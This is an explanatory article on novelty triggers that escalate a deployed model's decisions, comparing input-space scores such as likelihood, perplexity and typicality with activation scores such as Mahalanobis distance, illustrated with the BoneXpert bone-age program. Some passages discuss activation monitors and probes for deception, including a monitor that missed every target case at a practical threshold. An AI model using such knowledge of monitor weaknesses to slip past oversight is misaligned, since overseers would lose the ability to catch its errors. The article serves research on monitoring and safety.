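# Unusual inputs versus unusual activations as triggers for escalating a deployed model's decisions

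## What is a novelty trigger, and what is it meant to catch?

A novelty trigger is the part of an AI system that escalates a decision when a case looks unfamiliar. Escalating means passing the decision from the deployed model, the one in everyday use, to a human reviewer, a stronger model or a safe fallback such as refusing to answer. The deployed model handles ordinary cases by itself.

A novelty trigger needs a score for how much a new case differs from the usual ones, a threshold, and a rule for what happens when the score exceeds it. Designers can compute the score on the input itself, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, or on the model's activations, the numbers a neural network produces internally between input and answer. The two scores often differ on which cases are unusual. Much of what researchers know about them comes from work on out-of-distribution (OOD)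 detection, the task of recognising data from a different distribution than a given set of ordinary data.

### A trigger at work in hospitals

BoneXpert is a program that estimates how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors use this "bone age" when they diagnose growth disorders. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, reported that over 200 hospitals were running it, and described its trigger in detail. (The maker, Visiana, took part in the study.)

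The program looks for 21 bones in the fingers, palm and forearm. It discards any bone whose shape or density doesn't fit a statistical model of bones without severe abnormalities. It also discards any bone whose estimated age is too far from the average, which means more than 2.4 years when the bone age is above seven. If fewer than eight bones remain, it returns no bone age.

In *Comparison of bone age assessment*, Minty, Mahomed and colleagues (2025) tested the program on 260 X-rays in South Africa, one of which showed only the wrist. The program rejected that image because the finger bones were outside the picture and it could not find enough bones. In everyday practice, a radiologist would then read the image by hand. The score is the number of missing or discarded bones out of 21, and the program escalates an image when the score is above 13. This threshold, which requires at least 8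 accepted bones, is a compromise. Martin and colleagues write that any minimum from 5 to 11 would have had merit. They also report that when other researchers gave shoulder and chest X-rays to a deep-learning program for bone age without such a trigger, it returned completely wrong ages with no warning.

For an input x, the activations at a chosen layer of the model form a vector h = f(x), where f is the computation up to that layer. An input-space novelty score s(x) compares x with reference data, the ordinary cases that the designer has collected. An activation novelty score s(h) compares h with the activations that the same reference data produce. With either score, the trigger escalates the decision when the score exceeds a threshold τ. BoneXpert's check on each bone's appearance is close to a pure input-space score, but its check on each bone's age already draws on the program's own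 estimates.

### New, wrong and harmful

An operator might install a trigger to catch inputs that may come from a different distribution than the reference data, answers that may be wrong, or cases that may be harmful or high-stakes, which a person should see whatever the model does. The South African results suggest that one trigger does not cover all three.

BoneXpert's trigger rejected 6 of the 260 images. Among the images it accepted, 31 had a bone age that differed by more than 1.5 years from the average of three human readers. Minty and colleagues had another reader assess those 31. The new reading was closer to the original readers' than to BoneXpert's in 23 cases, and in 18 it also differed from BoneXpert's by more than 1.5 years. The human readers noticed something else of medical interest, such as an old fracture or malformed fingers, in 22 images, and the trigger rejected 2 of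 them. BoneXpert's training images came from Europe and the United States, so these children may also have been "new" in a way that a check for grossly abnormal bones does not measure.

Novelty, error and potential harm can each occur without the other two. BoneXpert rejects a healthy child's X-ray as outside its range if the hospital's software has sharpened it too heavily. A user can override the check with somewhat lower accuracy, so the answer may well be fine, and nothing is at stake because the child is healthy. Martin and colleagues found errors without novelty in six of 8,250 accepted images from Tübingen. The program missed the average of three fresh readings by more than 1.5 years on these six, even though it had trained on those images. Such errors cause no harm if no treatment depends on the bone age. An old fracture in an otherwise ordinary hand can matter even when the image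 is unremarkable and the bone age is right, because missing such a sign may have medicolegal consequences.

With language models, unusual inputs, wrong answers and harmful requests can also occur separately. A model may answer a question in a rare dialect well and get a common arithmetic problem wrong. The text of a plainly worded request for help poisoning someone isn't unusual, and if the model refuses, its answer isn't wrong either.

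Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, built this separation into a formal theory. They define novelty in the world, in what the sensors deliver and in the agent's internal state, with a separate test for each. They measure damage independently of all three, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. In a simulation where a cart balances a pole, they changed gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, and an agent that still assumed the old values performed just as well. They call novelty "managed" when it has this little effect on performance, "ignored" when the agent's internal state does not register it, and "faux" when, say, a transmission glitch makes an unchanged scene look new. Their distinction between sensor readings and internal state corresponds roughly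 to the one between input-space and activation scores.

An input is out-of-model-scope if this particular model errs on it, whether or not the input is novel. How well novelty predicts such errors is an empirical question.

### Novelty scores, probes and confidence

A designer can fit a novelty score on reference data from ordinary cases alone, without any examples of the failures it should catch. Its main attraction is that nobody has to foresee those failures.

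A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception, using labelled examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe responds to the property it was trained to detect, whether or not the case is new, and someone must first name that property and find examples of it.

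Output confidence is computed from the model's final probabilities. For a classifier, it is usually the maximum softmax probability, max p(y | x), which is the probability of the most likely label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this measures uncertainty between known labels rather than novelty. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two, yet be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous photograph. They object similarly to activation scores, because an airplane can also produce activations close to those of a cat.

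For generated text, the counterpart of output confidence is the perplexity of the model's own output, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model's probabilities. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested it on a summarizer trained on BBC news. Perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, so as a novelty score it rated the unfamiliar sources as less novel than the familiar one.

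Prompt perplexity is harder to classify. If the prompt has L tokens (words or pieces of words), its perplexity under the deployed model is

exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ).

This score uses the model's final probabilities, as output confidence does, but it belongs with the input-space scores because those probabilities are for words the user wrote. The classification is imperfect, because the same prompt would score differently under another model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this dependence on the model when it uses a statement's token probabilities to estimate how familiar the statement is to a given model. It averages only over content words, since common function words would otherwise dominate the average.

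Embeddings from a separate encoder also belong on the input side. A designer may run each prompt through a second network and measure distances between the resulting vectors. These vectors are activations of the second network, so they don't show what the deployed model computed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same distinction. It counts forecasts that a separate 14-billion-parameter model makes from the visible text as observable evidence, but not the monitored model's own activations.

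### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives cartoons. Under semantic shift, the content changes so that none of the model's labels is correct, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show one, both or neither.

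Many benchmarks count only semantic shift as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a classifier should be able to handle covariate shift, so inputs with only covariate shift count as in-distribution. But a hospital with a new X-ray machine may still want images from that machine flagged.

Near-OOD inputs resemble the reference data, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *COOkeD* defines these terms more precisely for images, using "near" for a semantic shift alone and "far" for a semantic shift combined with a large covariate shift. Ren and colleagues apply the terms more loosely to text. For their BBC summarizer, news from other publishers is near OOD, while chat dialogues and forum discussions are far OOD. A rare case is not necessarily OOD, since it may come from a sparse region of the same distribution.

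The right reference is less clear for large language models. In an example from *AP-OOD* (2026), a news summarizer receives a cooking recipe, which is clearly outside its distribution. But a general chatbot has trained on recipes, news and much of the rest of the web, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary for such models as blurry. The designer then has to choose the reference data, perhaps a month of a company's customer requests, and what counts as new depends on that choice.

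### Ten cases

Suppose a novelty score has rated ten invented cases, four of them OOD:

| Case | Novelty score | Distribution | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | OOD | right |
| B | 0.90 | OOD | wrong |
| C | 0.80 | ordinary | right |
| D | 0.70 | OOD | wrong |
| E | 0.60 | ordinary | right |
| F | 0.50 | ordinary | wrong |
| G | 0.40 | OOD | right |
| H | 0.30 | ordinary | right |
| I | 0.20 | ordinary | right |
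| J | 0.10 | ordinary | wrong |

With the threshold at 0.65, the trigger flags A, B, C and D. These include three of the four OOD cases, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and one of the six ordinary cases, a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four OOD cases but raises the FPR to 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR, and the area under it equals the chance that a random target case scores above a random non-target case, with ties counting as half. The table has four OOD cases and six ordinary ones, which make 24 pairs. A and B each score above all six ordinary cases, D above five and G above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

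If the target is wrong answers and the scores stay the same, B scores higher than five of the six correctly answered cases, D higher than four, F higher than three and J higher than none. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 12 of 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

A similar but less stark pattern appears in real models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) applied a novelty score to the activations of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. According to the summary in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), the score separated well-known from fabricated Polish names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, but was much less informative about whether the answer would be correct.

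How well a trigger works also depends on the kind of shift. One simple distance measure on the activations of Ren and colleagues' summarizer reached an AUROC of 0.995 on chat dialogues but only 0.651 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Gao reports an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 target cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

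BoneXpert's rejections give a rough idea of such rates in practice. *Deeplasia*, which presents a rival program, reports that BoneXpert rejected 11 of 25 X-rays of achondroplasia, a bone growth disorder, and 7 of 30 of pseudohypoparathyroidism, a hormonal disorder that can shorten the bones. If abnormal anatomy is the target, those are TPRs of 44% and 23%. *Acceleration of skeletal maturation in Central Europe over the last two decades* reports 34 rejections, or 2.0%, among healthy children. That is roughly the FPR for this target, and it includes any normal hands rejected only because the image was poor.

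### What activations can add

It is tempting to think that activations must contain something about a case that the input lacks. For a fixed model they cannot. Gao states this as a proposition. Let O be everything observable at the moment of monitoring, A = f(O) the activation that a frozen, deterministic model computes from it, and Y whatever the trigger should predict. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where the left side is the information that A gives about Y to someone who already has O. The argument is short. Once O is fixed, so is A, and any rule r(A) is also a rule on O, namely r(f(O)). The best possible detector on O therefore does at least as well as the best possible detector on A.

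However, r(f(O)) includes the whole network up to that layer, while a simple detector on the raw input has none of that processing. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion photograph, shown once as the file's raw code and once as a picture. The code holds more information, but only the picture would warn a person in time. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A linear probe on the raw input mislabelled 99% of validation images, while a probe on a late layer mislabelled 31%. The network had made the information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, without adding any.

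Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer can run. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves with X in hand, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

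If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, which processing X can never raise. Processing can raise it when V is limited. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it adds a great deal for a reader who cannot break the cipher. The argument for an activation score relies on the same effect, since a plain distance or a linear rule may detect something in h that it would miss in x. However, layers can also discard information a detector needs, in which case it is better to use the raw input.

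The ceiling applies only if O includes everything that went into the model: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. Suppose one detector reads only a user's latest message, "yes, go ahead", while another reads activations that also depend on the ten messages before it. The activation detector will probably perform better, but a text detector with the full history might have done equally well. Gao therefore requires anyone making such a comparison to state what O leaves out.

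*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows that a monitor with the model's weights, the numbers set by training, could compute everything in the activations from the transcript. A monitor without the weights can learn more from activations than from text, because activations also carry information about the weights, for example about a disposition that later training has put into the model. In one experiment, the transcript did not settle whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but a linear probe detected this in the activations of both models tested. When an operator replaces a model with a retrained version, the activations change, but a score based only on the text stays the same for every prompt.

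## How is novelty measured on the input itself?

The simplest input-space scores use no machine learning. A designer lists the conditions under which the model should operate, and a program checks each new case against the list before the model runs, as some aviation monitors do. For a bone-age model, the list might cover the child's age, the body part named in the image file's header, the pixel size and the range of brightness values. The score is the number of conditions the case violates, and the trigger escalates the case if it violates any.

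Such checks take almost no computation, and the reviewer can see exactly why a case was flagged. But they cover only what someone thought to list, and they usually test one quantity at a time. A recorded age of three and an adult-sized hand may each be within the limits, but together they suggest that someone has mixed up two patients' files. False alarms also add up. If 20 independent checks each flag 0.5% of ordinary cases, together they flag 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

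### Learning what ordinary inputs look like

A generative model can learn from the reference data which combinations of values are common. It gives each input x a density p(x), also called its likelihood, and the novelty score is −log p(x). The designer might set the threshold at the value that 1% of held-out ordinary inputs exceed. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses this kind of score to protect intrusion detectors in energy systems from attackers who try to copy them by sending synthetic queries. It flags any query whose likelihood falls below the range set by legitimate queries.

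There are several ways to compute p(x). An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN for images, predicts each value from the values before it and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to turn the input into a vector that should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). Its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

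The first term measures how probable the resulting vector is under the Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x.

Reconstruction error avoids densities. An autoencoder squeezes an input into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. After training on ordinary data it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the score is ‖x − g(x)‖², where g(x) is the rebuilt version. This fails if the model has learned to rebuild almost anything. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up photographs of textures and had a Diffusion Transformer remove it. This image generator had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and not on the texture collection, yet it often restored the textures accurately. (They show this with example images and give no error rate.)

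One-class methods draw a boundary around the reference data. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the data. With centre c and radius R, it minimizes

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where each ξᵢ lets one point lie outside the sphere at a price set by C. A new case is novel if it falls outside. On raw pixels this works poorly, since moving an object slightly to the left can change the distance more than replacing the object would.

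Deep SVDD therefore trains a network φ, with weights W, to bring ordinary inputs close to a fixed point c. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights small. The novelty score is ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². The network could cheat by mapping every possible input to c. To prevent this, designers leave out the constant (bias) terms in its layers, avoid activation functions with an upper limit, and set c to the average output of the untrained network. Like embeddings from a separate encoder, Deep SVDD counts as an input-space method.

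Perplexity applies density estimation to text. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.1 and a tenth has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is about 32. If the same odd token appears among 999 ordinary ones, the perplexity is 10.1, barely above the 10 that ordinary tokens alone would give. Some filters against attack prompts therefore score short windows of text as well as the whole prompt.

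### The likelihood paradox

Density estimation looks like the most principled of these methods, but it can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which shows house numbers from Google Street View. The house numbers received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Before this, the main obstacle to density estimation had long seemed to be that nobody could model images well enough.

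The paper reports likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The average was 3.386 on the CIFAR-10 training images, 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the house-number images in SVHN. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of a CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the difference.

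The same thing happened when a model trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) was tested on MNIST (handwritten digits). It scored 2.958 bits per dimension on the clothes and 1.833 on the digits. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a third type of generative model, also gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood, so for that pair the problem occurred in only one direction.

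As a trigger, such a score can be much worse than guessing. In a retest with a newer kind of flow, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured an AUROC of 0.105 for detecting SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the score would fix this case but ruin the detection of CIFAR-10 after training on SVHN, where the AUROC was 0.980. *FlowGuard* warns that designers must check whether high or low likelihood indicates trouble for their own data and model.

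The paradox seems to occur mostly in images and similar data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and found it consistently rare. The paper attributes this to tables having fewer dimensions and to their columns correlating less strongly than neighbouring pixels do. Density scores may therefore work well on loan applications even though they fail on photographs.

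### Typical sets

One explanation is that a distribution's density can be highest at a point very unlike its typical samples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, the log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the origin. But a random sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal values, which has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 units from the origin, and nearly all are between 53 and 58 units away.

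The density at the origin is e^1,536, or about 10^667, times the density at a distance of 55.4. Yet no one will ever draw a sample near the origin, because the volume there is so small. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^3,072, which more than cancels the gain in density. The samples lie in a thin shell called the typical set.

Halving every value in every sample, which for an image would roughly halve the contrast, moves the points to about 28 units from the origin and raises their log density by about 1,150. A density threshold would accept all of them, although the original distribution would practically never produce one.

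Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, and flagged only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each.

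A trigger usually has to work on one case at a time. On single images, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for the typicality score on SVHN, but only 0.421 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The images that scored as most novel were in-distribution CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. A new dataset can also happen to have the same likelihoods as the old one, and then no threshold on likelihood will separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues observed this when they gave CIFAR images to a Glow model trained on CelebA.

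### Simple images and background models

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, noticed that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour scored highest. When they averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks, its likelihood rose. Across their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so file size alone would have detected novelty about as well as the generative model.

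Their repair is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

An image is suspicious if a general-purpose compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the specialized model does. With Glow, this test raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. With a PixelCNN model, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

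Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the problem to background. In FashionMNIST pictures, the share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85. They trained a second model on copies of the data with typically 10% to 20% of the values randomly replaced. The replacement destroys the clothes or animals but keeps the general statistics, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods mostly reflects the content. Using this ratio raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. They suggest a similar split for text, between frequent function words and words that carry the meaning.

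Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a formula that connects these observations. If new data come from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

E[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q).

A novelty score should respond to the KL divergence, which measures how far Q is from the model. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the new data are and does not depend on the model. House numbers are farther from the model than photographs of animals and vehicles, but they also vary less, and a large enough difference in entropy outweighs the difference in distance. In a likelihood ratio, H(Q) appears in both terms and cancels.

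Researchers disagree about whether a perfect density model would also fail. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that it could, because of the entropy term. But they concede that if house numbers could never occur under the photograph distribution, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. Real models give them high densities, so poor fit probably explains part of the failure.

### How well the repairs hold up

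Most of these repairs were first shown to work on SVHN. Kim and Yoon (2026) compared them on ten pairs of datasets in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, using the same kind of flow throughout. The table shows the AUROC for four of the pairs, with the training data named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
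| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each repair helps on the first pair but does worse than guessing on at least one other. With a model trained on digits, the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio detect clothes poorly, though plain likelihood detects them almost perfectly. A designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't tell in advance which repair will help.

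The score in the last row is the highest cosine similarity between the new image and any reference image, and it uses no density. The similarity is computed on embeddings from ResNet-152, a separate classifier trained on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon use it to decide how much random noise to add to an image before the flow scores it. Less familiar images get more noise, which lowers their likelihood. The method works well, but it does about equally well when the flow receives only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the embedding, and similarity alone does as well or slightly better on most pairs.

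*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the usual fixes all reduce the generative model to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues keep more information by running a flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 noise values, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is ordinary. They use one statistic to test the shape of the values' distribution and another to test for patterns among the values. After training on CIFAR-10, the method reached an AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. Large areas of constant background still cause false alarms, because the flow does not turn them into proper noise even in familiar images.

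### What a density leaves out

Even a perfect p(x) would not answer the question a novelty trigger asks. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from elsewhere are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)],

where ID stands for in-distribution. A density model supplies only p(x | ID). Li and colleagues point out that this says nothing in general about the ratio, because p(x | OOD) is missing. A rare input may be even rarer elsewhere, and a common one may be far more common elsewhere. A likelihood ratio fills the gap with a guess, such as a compressor or a model of scrambled images, and works to the extent that the real novelties resemble the guess.

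The paper illustrates the problem with ordinary data from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and new data from N(2,1). A correct model of the ordinary data scores points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the designer instead gives the model a mean far below 0, the score increases with x and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. The correct model does worse because it rates points such as −3 as highly novel, even though −3 is almost 3,000 times as probable under the ordinary distribution as under the new one.

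The wrong model is still not a good choice in practice. If the new data came from N(−2,1), the wrong model would rank new and familiar inputs almost exactly backwards, while the correct model would do as well as before. A designer who knows nothing about the new data has reason to prefer the correct model's symmetric score, although it detects any particular kind of novelty somewhat less accurately than a score designed for that kind.

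Densities also depend on the scale used to record the input. Suppose a sensor reading x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that all readings have the same density. If an engineer records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a reading of x = 0.1 and about 0.56 for x = 0.9. The second reading now looks nine times as unusual as the first, though only the scale has changed. The ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) stays the same, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, conclude from this dependence that better density estimation alone cannot solve the problem and that designers have to build in prior knowledge. This is less of a problem for text, since a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, but a score based only on p(x | ID) still leaves out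 p(x | OOD).

Measuring typicality similarly requires choosing a statistic. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the origin is extremely untypical in its distance from the centre. Li and colleagues note that it is perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample.

Their experiments in 2025 suggest that better generative models do not remove the problem. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Detection was poor for the models with the worst fit, but beyond a certain point, fitting the portraits better made detection worse. The Diffusion Transformer, scored by its training loss, did reasonably well on wildlife and plant photographs from iNaturalist and failed badly on the textures. They argue that a detector should model a coarser description of the input that keeps only the differences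 the user cares about. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learns the breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, and that difference does not help it detect an airplane.

### What input scores notice

Input-space scores are computed on the input itself rather than on a coarser description of it. This is also their main strength, because they can reflect details that a classifier's layers have discarded.

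Ren and colleagues (2019) trained models on short DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on 60 classes that biologists discovered after 2016. A common distance measure on a classifier's activations had an AUROC of 0.525, hardly better than guessing. Plain likelihood reached 0.626 and the likelihood ratio 0.755, though they had tuned the ratio on other unfamiliar bacteria. They think the activation measure did poorly because the new classes are interspersed among the old ones on the evolutionary tree.

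Input scores can also reveal a failing sensor. Engineers design image classifiers to give the same answer when a picture is a little noisy or shifted, so the fault may not show up in the activations. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, plain likelihood separated photographs with several kinds of random noise from clean ones almost perfectly. But it rated blurred and low-contrast photographs as more ordinary than clean ones, with AUROCs of 0.19 to 0.26 for reduced contrast and most kinds of blur. A trigger based on likelihood would therefore be less likely to fire as a lens slowly went out of focus.

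The same sensitivity produces false alarms if the operator only wants to flag new content. The noise-based test of Bomatter and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.97 on JPEG-compressed photographs, 0.95 on pixelated ones and 0.82 on those with altered brightness. These changes do not affect what the picture shows, although severe versions may still mislead a classifier. Prompt perplexity has similar weaknesses, since typing errors, pasted code or a less common language can raise it even when the request is routine.

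Even image resizing can dominate the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a diffusion-based score separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999. The experimenters had blurred the CIFAR-10 images by enlarging them to match the CelebA portraits. When they shrank the portraits instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

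## How is novelty measured on a model's internal activations?

An activation score uses the deployed model's own layers as the coarser description of the input. The designer runs the reference data through the model once and stores the activation vectors h from a chosen layer, or a statistical summary of them. The designer doesn't need to retrain the model or build a second one, because the deployed model already computes h for every new case. The trigger only has to compare that vector with the stored vectors or summary.

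### Mahalanobis distance

The plainest comparison is the straight-line distance from the average reference vector. But activations usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a deviation of two units may be routine in one direction and extraordinary in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

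d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose h has only two components, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean. The first is one standard deviation away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1. The second is four standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

A single mean makes little sense for a classifier, since cats and trucks produce very different activations. The usual version computes a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix for all classes together. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

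s(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes reduces the data needed per class. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 values, and ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer cases than dimensions has no inverse, so a separate matrix for each class would not work without further assumptions. An operator with a thousand customer requests as reference data has the same problem with a language model, and has to reduce the number of dimensions first or simplify Σ.

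### Choosing a layer and pooling

Most detectors for classifiers use the penultimate layer, just before the model computes its class scores. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the original Mahalanobis method from 2018 used both lower and upper layers, and that researchers have since moved to the penultimate layer alone. An image's content is easy to read off from late layers, but by then the model has had more opportunity to discard details such as noise and blur. Some newer detectors for language models follow the activations from layer to layer, or first split them into simpler features using a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

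At each layer, a language model produces one vector per token, so the designer must also choose how to combine these into a single vector for the whole text. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) averaged the final layer's vectors, giving 2,880 values per sentence for GPT-OSS-20B and 1,024 for BERT-large. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise applies Mahalanobis distance to one vector per text.

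Averaging the vectors across all tokens can hide a short strange passage, as averaging does with perplexity. If one token in 1,000 produces a vector 50 units from its usual place, the average moves by only 0.05 units. The alternative is to use the last token's vector. In a model that processes text from left to right, this vector can reflect everything before it, but it also depends on how the text ends.

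### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that Mahalanobis distance detects far-OOD inputs well but often fails on near-OOD ones. To see why, they split the distance into contributions from separate directions, the eigenvectors of Σ:

d²(h) = Σ_j l_j² / λ_j,

where l_j is how far h lies from the mean in direction j, and λ_j is the variance in that direction. Dividing by the variance means that each direction contributes about 1 on average for an ordinary input, even if it has nothing to do with the content. In a model trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In all the others they looked like ordinary images, and the sum over those directions swamped the useful part. The AUROC was 0.750.

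Their fix is to fit a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the reference data without regard to class, and to subtract the distance from it:

s(h) = min_c [ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀) ].

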